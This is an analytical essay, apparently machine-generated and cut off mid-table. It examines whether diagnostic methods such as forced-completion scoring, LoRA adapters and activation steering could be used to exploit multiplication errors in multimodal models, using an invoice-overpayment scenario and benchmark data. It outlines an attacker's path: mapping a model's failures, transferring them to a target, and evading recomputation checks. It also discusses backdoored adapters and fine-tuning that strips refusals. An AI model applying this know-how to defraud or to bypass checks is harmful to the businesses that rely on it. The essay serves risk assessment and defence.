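# Misuse of fine-tuning and activation steering to find and exploit reasoning failures in deployed multimodal AI systems

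## Diagnostic methods and how they could be misused

Multimodal AI models take in images and sound as well as text, and companies build them into systems that handle documents. Suppose a company uses such a system to pay its suppliers. A supplier sends in a photo of an invoice for 689 valves at $478 each. The system reads the two numbers, multiplies them and approves payment of the result, which should be $329,342. Even without an attack, the model could get a carried digit wrong by one and give $339,342, and the company would overpay by $10,000.

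Researchers use three methods to study why such errors happen. They score text that they wrote themselves, train small add-ons that change how a model behaves, and alter the numbers inside a model while it runs. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) used scoring and add-ons to study multiplication, and warned that the same techniques could be used to find and exploit arithmetic failures in deployed systems. How seriously to take the warning depends on what each method requires and what else has to go right for someone misusing it.

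### From a photograph to a sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a vocabulary of about 250,000 text tokens for the model of the same name, a recent one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

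The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how a photograph is converted into tokens in the family of models that Balter and colleagues probed. A separate network, the vision encoder, converts patches of the picture into vectors. A small connecting network then compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single visual token, whose vector has the same width as the vectors for text. After that, the model treats visual and text tokens much the same. In the preceding generation, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, the image vectors take their places in the sequence like those of any other token. Sound is processed similarly. The audio encoder in Qwen3.8-Omni produces roughly one token every 160 milliseconds, so taking four seconds to read out "689 times 478" adds about 25 tokens.

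The same layers therefore do the multiplication whichever channel the numbers came through. When processing an invoice, the model may misread the 689, or it may read both numbers correctly and compute the wrong product. Balter and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the computation, since their models passed matched reading checks more than 99% of the time.

### Scoring, adapting and steering

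The first method uses token loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token. More probable tokens have lower loss. For example, a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61.

In forced completion, the experimenter chooses a continuation and has the model score it instead of letting the model write its own. For example, if the model gives the three tokens of one continuation probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and those of another 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the average losses are 0.84 and 1.61. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.08 and 0.008, so the continuation with the lower loss is ten times as likely. Averaging over tokens matters when the lengths differ, because each extra token adds to the total loss and a longer continuation would otherwise score worse just for being longer.

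Balter and colleagues wrote short openings for three heuristics, or procedures for multiplying: columnar multiplication as taught in schools, decomposition (47 × 36 as 40 × 36 plus 7 × 36), and rounding followed by a correction. They placed each opening after a problem and compared the model's loss on it with the loss on a neutral opening. The comparison shows which kind of opening the model rates most likely but, as they caution, not which procedure it then carries out.

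The second method changes the model. Much of a layer consists of a matrix of weights, W₀, which multiplies an incoming vector x. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, can alter every entry. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes W₀ and trains an added update that is the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA, so the layer now computes W₀x + BAx.

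B has as many rows as W₀ but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W₀. The rank r can be very small. Hu and colleagues ran some of their tests on GPT-3, a large language model in which one such matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds 150,994,944 weights. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304 weights, or one for every 1,536 in the original. Using this rank and adapting only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

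That file is an adapter, which anyone with the base model can load, remove or swap for another. Balter and colleagues trained one adapter for each of three heuristics to see whether the updates pointed in different directions and whether any of them improved the arithmetic. Mostly they made it worse. The small file is convenient for diagnosis, but it is also easy to pass on to strangers.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone. Activations are the vectors that a model computes on the way from its input to its output, and steering adds something to them at a chosen layer:

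h′ = h + αv.

Activation steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. For example, if h is (1, 2), v is (0.5, −1) and α is 2, the new activation is (2, 0). Real vectors have thousands of entries. Researchers commonly compute v by running the model on two contrasting sets of inputs, averaging the activations over each set and subtracting one average from the other. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same method using pictures that do and do not contain a given concept.

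The subtraction captures every systematic difference between the two sets, including any unintended ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format as examples. A vector meant to capture "decomposition" might partly capture "longer answers", and a change in accuracy after adding it would then be weak evidence about heuristics.

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare these methods by which part of the process they change. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations. They stress that steering is reversible. Its effect ends when the steering stops, so anyone misusing it would need lasting control over the computer that runs the model, whereas altered weights keep working after the person who altered them loses access.

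### Levels of access

Security researchers classify attacks by how much access the attacker has to a system, and auditors of AI models have adopted the same scheme. Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as including weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access falls between the two, and its definitions vary, with some including a partial view of activations. The kind relevant to forced completion is narrower and consists of outputs plus some scores, such as losses.

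The levels of access are ordered. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that someone with the weights can always compute the probabilities, and someone with the probabilities always knows more than someone who sees only answers. Forced completion needs grey-box access that provides scores for text the experimenter supplied, not just for text the model generated. Steering needs white-box access.

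LoRA is harder to classify because it doesn't always require access to the model's weights. Training an adapter on one's own hardware does, but some companies let customers upload examples and use a fine-tuned copy without ever seeing its weights. This changes only that customer's copy. Everyone else, including the company in the invoice example, continues to use the original.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes one reason for developers to withhold log-probabilities, which is that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Without them, researchers need other methods. For *CxMP* (2026), a test of how well models grasp grammatical constructions, the experimenters computed sentence probabilities where they could. For chat models such as GPT-5, whose probabilities were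 unavailable, they asked the model which of two sentences was more likely. This substitute is workable for some purposes, but it measures the model's answer to a question about likelihood, not the likelihood itself.

Balter and colleagues faced the same limit. They measured accuracy on models from several companies, but ran their probes and adapters only on two openly available Qwen3-VL models, where they could get the losses they needed.

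### The warning and what it takes

The paper's limitations section ends with a one-sentence warning that forced-completion loss and LoRA "could in principle be repurposed" to find and exploit arithmetic errors in deployed multimodal systems. The paper therefore calls for adversarial testing and for safeguards that can verify a computation. It does not mention activation steering, which is relevant here because it is another way to probe and change a model's reasoning, and because it requires more access than the techniques the paper names.

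They did not attempt such an attack. They also left scanned documents and systems that use tools to future work, so their experiments do not cover the invoice case. The attack therefore remains possible only in principle, and five things would have to happen for it to work in practice.

1. Someone measures the failures. Black-box access is enough: put many multiplications with known answers to the model and count the errors. Balter and colleagues drew their accuracy curves for commercial models this way, and found that errors rise with arithmetic load (C), the total number of digits in both factors times the number of non-zero digits. For 689 × 478 that is 6 × 6, or 36. The product of such work is a failure map, a record of which kinds of input a model gets wrong, and how often. Grey-box access would let the attacker add losses to the map, and white-box access would add experiments with adapters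 and steering.

2. The failures hold in the target. The target is a deployed system, which means a model in use together with the tools, checks and people around it. A supplier may be able to query the same model through an ordinary account and still learn little about the invoice system, which might pass every multiplication to a calculator. Testing the system itself takes black-box access to it, and for a supplier that could mean sending real invoices and seeing what the company pays. The alternative is to rely on transfer, where an input that misleads one model also misleads another. This requires white-box or grey-box access to some open model but none to the target. In exchange, the attacker has to bet that the two fail alike.

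3. A failing input reaches the system. No access to the model is necessary here, only control over something it will process. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this capability "resource control" and gives documents and web pages as examples. A supplier has it already. What the supplier lacks is a free choice of numbers, since the company knows that it ordered 689 valves and what price it agreed to.

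4. Someone relies on the wrong answer. This too requires no access to the model, and depends on how the company works. NIST draws attention to applications that turn a model's output into a command and execute it without human supervision, and automatic payment fits that description. The error must also point the right way. If a model tends to skip one of the partial products, its total comes out too low and the supplier loses money. A failure map that records only right and wrong leaves this out.

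5. The error escapes checking. The obvious check is recomputation: ordinary code repeats the calculation and compares the result with the model's answer. Any pocket calculator can manage 689 × 478. To plan around such a check the attacker has to know whether it exists, and even the model's full weights would not reveal that. It takes information about the deployment, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classes separately as "outside-the-box" access. Recomputation has a gap, though. If the code works from the digits that the model extracted, it will catch a bad product and miss a misread 689.

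The chance of harm is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the steps before it. If each of the five chances were 50%, the chance of harm would be 1 in 32. I would not rely on that figure to defend a payment system, because the steps are unlikely to be independent. A company that pays without anyone checking probably also never set up a recomputation.

The diagnostic methods are relevant only to measuring failures and searching for ones that transfer. An attacker could do without them, since counting wrong answers produces a map of failures without losses, adapters or steering. The methods may still add something. Counting errors yields one bit per problem, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand problems takes thousands of queries to pin down. A loss gives a graded number for every problem, even when the final answer is right, so it might expose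 a weak spot sooner. But that helps only if the loss predicts wrong products, and a model's preference for one heuristic's opening lines doesn't show that it does.

### Finding, inducing and planting a failure

Three different activities go by the name of exploiting a model's failures, and evidence about one is often a poor guide to the others.

Finding a failure means discovering that the model already gets certain ordinary inputs wrong. For example, given a clean photograph of a genuine invoice, the model may miscalculate 689 × 478. Black-box access is enough to find such errors. The warning most directly describes this activity, but it is hard to classify using the security literature. NIST's taxonomy excludes flaws such as inaccuracy when they cause failures outside adversarial use, yet a supplier who learns of an inaccuracy and arranges orders to profit from it is using the flaw adversarially,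 even though no adversary created it.

Inducing a failure means crafting an input that makes a model err where it would otherwise have been right, without changing the model's weights. For example, a supplier might alter a photograph so slightly that a clerk still sees 689 but the model's answer changes. An attacker can calculate which alterations will work if they have white-box access; with only black-box access, they can search by querying the model repeatedly, or craft the image on an open model and hope it also works on the target.

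Planting a failure means changing the model's weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to do this: slipping bad examples into someone's training data, editing the weights directly, publishing a doctored adapter for others to download, and uploading data to a fine-tuning service. The planted fault may be a backdoor, which appears only when an input meets some condition and leaves behaviour otherwise normal. An invoice model with a backdoor could pass every routine test and still overpay one supplier. The attacker has to get the altered model or adapter into the company's system, and a published adapter has no effect there until someone at the company loads it.

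Balter and colleagues trained adapters that changed model weights and made arithmetic worse, which is technically similar to planting a flaw. But the damage was a side effect in copies the experimenters controlled, and it was not limited to a chosen trigger.

### Wrong answers and missing refusals

Much of the research on attacking models is about getting past refusals rather than exploiting reasoning failures. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, and attackers try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning or get around them with a carefully worded prompt (a jailbreak). *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks and data poisoning as the main ways of attacking a model through data, and leaves classical adversarial examples to earlier surveys. NIST distinguishes the two aims, calling it an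 "integrity violation" to force a system to produce wrong output that serves the attacker, and "misuse enablement" to circumvent restrictions on the system's use.

Someone who removes a model's refusals usually wants the output for personal use. Nobody else has to rely on it, and there may be no one checking it, so the last two of the five steps are unnecessary. The supplier with the invoice needs both. Refusals also seem easy to weaken. Li and colleagues found that even harmless training examples can weaken them in models trained to follow instructions. A high success rate in that work shows that fine-tuning can undo trained refusals, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could make a model misprice 689 valves. A line of ordinary code can detect that mistake, but not most harmful answers.

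## Benchmark tests of multiplication in text, images and audio

Models differ in how often they would misprice 689 valves. Balter and colleagues tested seven models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and xAI.

### The paired problems

The benchmark consists of 10,000 multiplications, each available as typed text, an image and a recording. All three versions contain the same two numbers, so easier problems can't explain a model's better results on text. Balter and colleagues also tested numbers spelled out as words, both typed and in images, so most models received four kinds of input. Gemini 2.5 Flash and an audio version of GPT-4o also received the recordings.

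Older benchmarks make this sort of comparison difficult. GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, requires a model to understand a story and plan a solution before it calculates anything, whereas a bare multiplication requires only reading and calculating. A wrong final answer on a GSM8K problem therefore doesn't show which step failed.

The numbers come from templates in which V stands for a random digit and 0 for a zero. The paper lists seven: V, VV, VVV, V0, V00, VV0 and V0V. For example, 47 fits VV, 400 fits V00 and 305 fits V0V. Because of the zeros, problems of the same length can take different amounts of work. Both 689 × 478 and 400 × 300 contain six digits, but the second takes little more work than 4 × 3.

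### Arithmetic load

Arithmetic load (C) is the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of non-zero digits, so it accounts for both length and zeros. For 47 × 36, C is 4 × 4 = 16. For 400 × 300, it is 6 × 2 = 12, a third of the invoice's load of 36.

C is a proxy for the number of steps in a multiplication. Long multiplication multiplies every non-zero digit of one number by every non-zero digit of the other, which makes four single-digit products for 47 × 36 and nine for 689 × 478. Balter and colleagues prove that the number of these products never exceeds C/4, and in both examples it equals C/4.

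Load is only a rough proxy for the work involved, though. The problem 9 × 12,345 also has a load of 36 but requires multiplying only five pairs of digits, and 111 × 111 has the same load but requires no carrying. Balter and colleagues kept the simple measure because more elaborate counts that included carries predicted accuracy only slightly better.

For each model and type of input, they fitted a logistic curve to the right and wrong answers:

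P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

Here β₀ sets how well the model does on easy problems, and β₁, which is negative, sets how fast accuracy falls as the load grows. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, β₀ is 5.9834 and β₁ is −0.1167 when the problems are typed as numerals. At C = 16, β₀ + β₁C is 4.1162 and the predicted accuracy is 98%. At C = 36, predicted accuracy drops to 86%, so the model would get the invoice wrong about one time in seven. At C = 64, the load of two four-digit numbers without zeros, predicted accuracy is 18%.

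Each step of a multiplication seems to become less reliable as the problem gets longer. If each of N steps failed independently with the same probability p, a possible model that Balter and colleagues mention, accuracy would be (1 − p)^N. The fitted curve falls much faster than that. The problem 47 × 36 has four single-digit products and 98% accuracy, which implies a p of about 0.4%. At that rate, accuracy on a problem with 16 single-digit products would be 94%, but the fitted curve gives 18%, which would require a p of about 10%. Counting additions and carries as steps doesn't close the gap, because their number grows roughly in line with the number of single-digit products.

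### Accuracy by model and type of input

The curves are easier to compare by the load at which predicted accuracy falls to 50%. The table gives this threshold for the six models with fitted curves. A higher number means that the model handles longer problems. The last column gives the error rate that the same curves predict for each model on a multiplication like the invoice's in a clean image.

| Model | Typed numerals | Typed words | Image of numerals | Image of words | Audio | Predicted errors at C = 36, image of numerals |
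|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 53 | 11% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 65 | 62 | 51 | – | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 74 | – | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 61 | – | 0.8% |

The type of input makes little difference for four of the six models. Their thresholds vary by less than two points, which may be noise, since the published fits don't include margins of error. The clearest exception is Grok 4.20, which has a threshold of 70 for typed numerals and 51 for images of words. GPT-5.4 also does worse on images of words. In the two cases with audio results, performance is not visibly worse.

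The thresholds can mislead anyone interested in invoices, because they describe much longer multiplications. Qwen3-VL-235B has a higher threshold than GPT-5.4, but at C = 36 its predicted error rate is about four times as high. The two curves cross because GPT-5.4's accuracy starts higher and falls more steeply. A supplier who targeted the model with the lower threshold would therefore choose GPT-5.4, even though its predicted error rate at C = 36 is lower.

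According to the abstract, R², the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that load accounts for, is above 0.5. This is true for 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input. The exceptions are Grok 4.20 on images of words (0.41) and Qwen3-VL-235B on all four types of input (0.35 to 0.38). On typed numerals, the 235B model's fitted accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over about 46 units of load, compared with 27 for GPT-5.4. Because this decline is gradual, many problems fall in a range where the 235B model could get the answer right or wrong, and load doesn't help much to predict which.

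The benchmark's seven templates stop at three digits, so they can't produce a load above 36, but the curves run to 100 and every threshold in the table is 50 or higher. The tests must have included longer numbers that the benchmark's description leaves out.

According to Balter and colleagues, accuracy often approaches zero above a load of 100. Their separate set of 144 problems, used mainly for forced completion, had an average load of 177, yet the two Qwen models got between 46% and 58% right. These results can both hold because the loads in that set vary widely. Roughly a third of the set is built around round numbers no higher than 500, which keeps the load at 36 or below, so much longer problems must raise the average. A model that solved the short problems and failed the long ones would score about half.

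### Reading and calculating

The models passed more than 99% of the reading checks with every type of input, so Balter and colleagues attribute most errors to the calculation.

The reading checks are convincing evidence that misreading causes few of the weaker models' errors. Qwen3-VL-30B's predicted error rate on images of numerals is 16% at C = 36, and misreading could account for only about one of those 16 percentage points. The checks are much less informative about GPT-5.4. Its predicted error rate is 0.8%, which is less than the 1% that the checks leave open, so misreading could in principle explain all its mistakes on invoice-sized problems. Ruling this out would require reading accuracy for each model, but the paper reports only a single overall figure of 99%.

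At C = 36, Grok 4.20 has a predicted error rate of 3% for typed words and 21% for images of words, even though it reads the images almost perfectly. Numbers that arrive through the vision encoder may be harder for the later layers to use, even when the model can name them. Alternatively, the model may read numbers less accurately when it also has to multiply them. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

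All of the images were clean renderings that contained only the problem. Accuracy can be far lower when a model has to find the quantities in a picture. *GSM8K-V* (2025) presents school word problems as pictures instead of text. Gemini 3 Pro solved 59% of the picture versions and 96% of the text versions, while GPT-5 solved 30% and 95%. People solved 91% of the picture versions. Besides reading digits, the model has to work out from a scene which quantities matter and how they relate.

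A photographed invoice probably falls between the two tests. Its digits are printed, but they appear in a table among dates, part numbers and tax rates, and the paper may be creased. The 99% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for invoices.

### Why transformers find multiplication hard

All of these models are built on the transformer, a network that processes a sequence of tokens and uses attention to bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Multiplication puts heavy demands on attention because each digit of the answer can depend on many digits of the numbers being multiplied.

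The hundreds digit of 689 × 478 depends on six products of single digits. Three of them belong in the hundreds column (9 × 4, 8 × 7 and 6 × 8) and add up to 140. The other three determine the 13 that carries over from the tens column. The total is 153, so the digit is 3, and 15 carries over to the thousands. The task is harder still for a model that writes its answer from left to right, because it has to write the leading digit before any of the columns whose carries affect it.

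Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) call this a long-range dependency in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. They studied it by training small transformers from scratch to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they wrote the numbers backwards, so that the carries ran in the direction of writing. After standard training on 80,800 problems with their answers, a two-layer network got less than 1% of the products entirely right. It got about 81% of the digits right but never learned the middle ones, which depend on the most digit products. A 12-layer network did no better.

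They then trained the two-layer network in two other ways. In the first, the examples initially contained every intermediate step, and the experimenters gradually deleted the steps until only the question and answer remained. The network reached 100% accuracy. In the second, they added a training target that made the network predict the running total for each column, and it reached 99%. Two layers were therefore enough, but standard training had not produced the solution.

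To see what the successful network did differently, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the network with standard training, some digits of the question had no effect on the middle digits of the answer, though they should have. They did have an effect in the successful network, whose first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the sequence, and whose second layer collected the results it needed.

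In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis, arguing that the dependency comes from writing the digits in a row and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself. If the digit products are placed on a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only exchanges between neighbouring cells. Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to apply one such local rule repeatedly. After training on binary numbers of at most 6 bits, it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without a mistake. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on numbers longer than those in training.

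The disagreement matters more for designing new networks than for predicting the behaviour of existing ones. Language models do read digits in a row, and both accounts suggest they should do better when they write out intermediate results. Each token they write gives them another pass through their layers, and they can look back at a partial product instead of reconstructing it. Difficulty keeping track of everything at once might also explain why each step becomes less reliable in longer problems.

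Neither account implies that ordinary language models cannot learn to multiply. Bai and colleagues mention a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95%. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago article about their research, describes even state-of-the-art systems as failing at four-digit multiplication, which is no longer true.

### Newer models and longer answers

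Gemini 3.1 Pro, the seventh model in the benchmark, made no errors up to C = 100 with any type of input. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took more than an hour for each type of input, while the others took minutes. Balter and colleagues then extended the range to C = 400. Accuracy began to decline near C = 360, the load of 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970, which is far above that of the multiplications on most invoices.

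Several other recent models also manage very long multiplications. In the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, GitHub user sanand0 (2025) gave 67 models seven problems, five times each. The easiest was 12 × 12 and the hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which has a load of 324. In an update from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 gave 35 correct answers out of 35, and Qwen 3.7 Plus made one error. Gemini 3.1 Pro made five errors, which would be consistent with failing the hardest problem every time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite made 25 errors.

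In the original run in May 2025, no model solved the hardest problem. Comparisons with that result are unreliable because JavaScript had rounded the expected product, so the test may have marked correct answers as wrong.

The perfect scores don't rule out error rates high enough to matter for payments. A model that gets 8% of such problems wrong would still answer 35 in a row correctly about one time in twenty. The problems were also all typed, so the test doesn't measure multiplication from images or audio. Bai and colleagues point out that proprietary models that multiply correctly may be relying on tools. Someone with black-box access can't tell from a correct answer whether the model used one.

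The risk to a company that pays invoices depends heavily on which model it uses and how long it lets the model work. The best models of mid-2026 would be unlikely to get 689 × 478 wrong. But long answers are slower and more expensive, so a company that processes thousands of documents a day has a reason to choose a small model or cap the length of its answers. A map of a model's failures made with a generous limit may not be accurate when the same model has a tight limit.

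### What ordinary queries can reveal

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) examined what models' wrong answers look like, which a curve of accuracy against load does not show. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, including every possible pair of one- and two-digit numbers. They allowed at most ten tokens per answer, which left no room for written steps. Accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

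The errors followed clear patterns. When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, it missed by only 1.1% on average. That would be about $3,600 on the invoice's total of $329,342, which a clerk glancing at it would probably not notice. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of the model's wrong digits were off by exactly one, as when $329,342 becomes $339,342. In the tens column, 93% of its wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with 44% for random guessing.

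The odd-even pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models that Bolton and colleagues tested, and they did not find it in Llama or Gemma. They also tried to predict the errors with a theory that works for addition, where mistakes cluster around sums that only just produce a carry or only just fail to. For multiplication, the theory did worse than assuming a constant error rate. Problems with more carries were harder overall, but there is still no formula that predicts which multiplications a model will get wrong, so a supplier would have to find them by testing the model. An average miss of 1.1% also ignores direction, so it does not show whether the supplier would gain or lose.

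It also matters whether a model fails the same problem every time. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems with 1 to 10 digits, and 32 attempts at each. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once.

Two models with the same accuracy curve can fail in different ways, and repeating the queries reveals the difference. Suppose that both score 50%, but one always solves the same half of the problems while the other has an even chance on every problem. After 32 attempts at each problem, the first model has still solved only half of them, and the second has solved practically all of them at least once. The first model is the better target because its failures are consistent, so asking it twice wouldn't expose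 them. A company that asked the second model twice and compared the answers would catch many of its errors.

None of these accuracy measurements required access to losses, weights or activations. A supplier wouldn't have to write the test, since all 10,000 problems can be downloaded from Hugging Face's *MultimodalMathBenchmarks* as text, images and recordings, along with the correct product and load for each. At GPT-5.4's predicted error rate for multiplications the size of the invoice's, a thousand queries would produce about eight mistakes. The supplier would learn something about how GPT-5.4 handles clean images, but not how the company's own system handles photographs of paper.

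## Experiments with forced completion and low-rank adapters

Finding eight mistakes in a thousand queries is slow. Forced completion might speed up the search by giving every problem a graded score. Balter and colleagues used it with low-rank adapters to study which heuristics the two open Qwen models prefer, not to find weaknesses to exploit. An attacker would start with the same tools, so the study's results give some idea of what those tools could reveal.

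### How the probe works

Balter and colleagues first needed problems for which one heuristic is clearly best, so they estimated how much work each heuristic would take. For columnar multiplication, they counted one single-digit product for every pair of digits, plus a small amount for carries. Decomposition can skip the zeros in one of the numbers. The work required for rounding depends on how far the two numbers are from a shared round number. For example, 300 × 47 suits decomposition because 300 has only one non-zero digit, so decomposition takes two single-digit products while columnar multiplication takes six. They kept a problem only if the best heuristic required less work than the others by a fixed margin, and they aimed for roughly equal numbers of problems suited to each heuristic. The finished set has 1,000 problems, of which they used 144 for testing.

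The probe has four steps:

1. Place an opening after the problem. Each heuristic has its own openings, in several paraphrases, and a neutral opening promises only to work step by step.

2. Compute the opening's average token loss. For an opening h with T tokens x₁, …, x_T after a problem c, this is

   ℓ(h) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

3. Subtract the loss of the neutral opening: Δℓ(h) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(neutral). This removes anything that makes all the openings more or less likely after a particular problem.

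4. Compare the three differences. The heuristic with the lowest one counts as the model's preference.

If the two openings have the same number of tokens, Δℓ has an exact meaning:

log [p(h | c) / p(neutral | c)] = −T × Δℓ(h).

If both openings have 10 tokens and Δℓ is −0.506, the 30B model's average for decomposition on typed problems, the logarithm of their probability ratio is 5.06. The model therefore assigns the decomposition opening about 158 times the probability of the neutral one.

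A lower average loss reliably identifies the more likely opening only when both openings have the same number of tokens. The 30B model's average losses were 7.02 for the decomposition opening and 7.53 for the neutral one. If the decomposition opening had 12 tokens and the neutral one 10, their total losses would be 84.2 and 75.3, and the neutral opening would be about 8,000 times as likely despite its higher average loss. The openings in the experiment were similar in length but not identical, so Balter and colleagues describe Δℓ in such cases as a "normalized naturalness score", not as an exact rule for deciding which opening is more likely.

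### Preferences of the two Qwen models

The table shows the neutral opening's loss and how far each heuristic's loss was above or below it. The last column gives the share of problems for which the model's preferred heuristic also had the lowest loss.

| Model and input | Neutral loss | Decomposition | Rounding | Columnar | Preferred heuristic was cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, typed | 7.53 | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.44 | 34.0% |
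| 30B, image | 4.50 | +0.92 | +1.65 | +0.98 | 33.3% |
| 235B, typed | 4.91 | +1.47 | +1.88 | +2.34 | 28.5% |
| 235B, image | 4.19 | +1.46 | +2.21 | +2.27 | 30.6% |

Decomposition had the lowest loss of the three heuristics in every row, so Balter and colleagues conclude that both models favour it. But in three of the four rows, the neutral opening had a lower loss than any heuristic. All the openings were also unlikely. A loss of 7.02 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100 per token, so the probe mostly ranks sentences the model would hardly ever write by itself.

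The wording of a heuristic affects the loss at least as much as the choice of heuristic. On typed problems, the 30B model's losses for decomposition and rounding differ by 0.06, while its losses for different paraphrases of the same heuristic have an average standard deviation of 0.39. The published margins of error, 0.01 or 0.02, describe variation between problems, so testing more problems with the same paraphrases would shrink them without correcting for an unlucky choice of words. The difference between heuristics is clearer for the 235B model, whose losses for decomposition and rounding on typed problems differ by 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.40 between paraphrases.

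An attacker would care most about the last column, because finding weak spots requires a score that varies informatively from problem to problem. The three types of problem are about equally common, so guessing would match the heuristic that takes the least work about one time in three. With 144 problems, luck alone would typically shift that rate by about four percentage points, so all four results are compatible with guessing.

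The probe may still measure the models' preferences correctly. The label on each problem describes the heuristic that takes the least work for that problem, and a model might lean towards decomposition however much work it takes. But then the preference would be much the same for 300 × 47 and 689 × 478, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two problems.

A second measure supports the same conclusion. Balter and colleagues converted the losses into shares that add up to 100% across the three heuristics and the neutral opening, so an even split would give each 25%. On typed problems that suit decomposition, decomposition's share was 27.9% for the 30B model. Its share is about 29% when the same formula is applied to the model's average losses over all 144 problems. These two kinds of share differ by less than three percentage points for every combination of model, input and heuristic.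 The models therefore showed little or no extra support for a heuristic on problems designed to suit it.

To check whether the probe merely detects familiar phrases, the experimenters repeated it with paraphrases in a different style, expecting the match rates to collapse if it did. The rates moved by less than three points, which they took as evidence that the probe picks up more than wording. However, a rate already near chance can't fall much further. The standard deviation between paraphrases did rise, from 0.39 to 0.71, for the 30B model on typed problems.

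Even a reliable preference for an opening might be a poor predictor of the model's eventual answer. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) contains an example involving an illustrated science question. When the experimenters scored the answer letters directly, the model gave the correct option, C, a probability of 0.904. When they added a prefix that called for reasoning and scored the letters immediately, it gave the first option, A, a probability of 0.980. The model returned to C when it was allowed to reason freely. A map based on the scores after the prefix would have listed this question as a failure, although the model could answer it.

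### Correct and incorrect steps

Balter and colleagues also applied forced completion to the arithmetic itself. For each problem, they wrote one correct intermediate step and one plausible but incorrect step in the same form, then compared the losses on the two. For example, the correct step for 47 × 36 might be 40 × 36 = 1,440 and the incorrect one 40 × 36 = 1,340.

On typed problems, both models preferred the correct step every time. On images, the 235B model again made no mistakes, and the 30B model preferred the incorrect step in three of the 144 cases, all of them problems that suit rounding. Yet the models got only about half of the final products right. Because they preferred the correct step on nearly every problem, this test can't distinguish the problems a model will solve from those it won't. A model can recognise a correct step and still make mistakes when it has to produce a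 long series of them.

The size of the gap between the two losses varies more, and a small gap might in principle mark a problem on which the model is unreliable, but the evidence is not encouraging. On problems that suit decomposition, the 235B model's average gap fell from 1.98 for typed numbers to 0.09 for images, while its accuracy on the full test set fell only from 58% to 54%. Balter and colleagues had losses and final answers for the same problems, but they don't report whether small gaps went with wrong answers.

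### Adversarial traps

The study comes closest to an attack with its 30 traps, which are problems written to exploit known weaknesses of particular heuristics. For each heuristic, the table compares its share of support on the ordinary test problems that suit it with its share on the traps aimed at it. All figures are for typed problems.

| Heuristic | 30B, ordinary | 30B, traps | 235B, ordinary | 235B, traps |
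|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 26.5% | 34.5% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Decomposition | 27.9% | 24.1% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Columnar | 25.8% | 31.7% | 5.9% | 12.1% |

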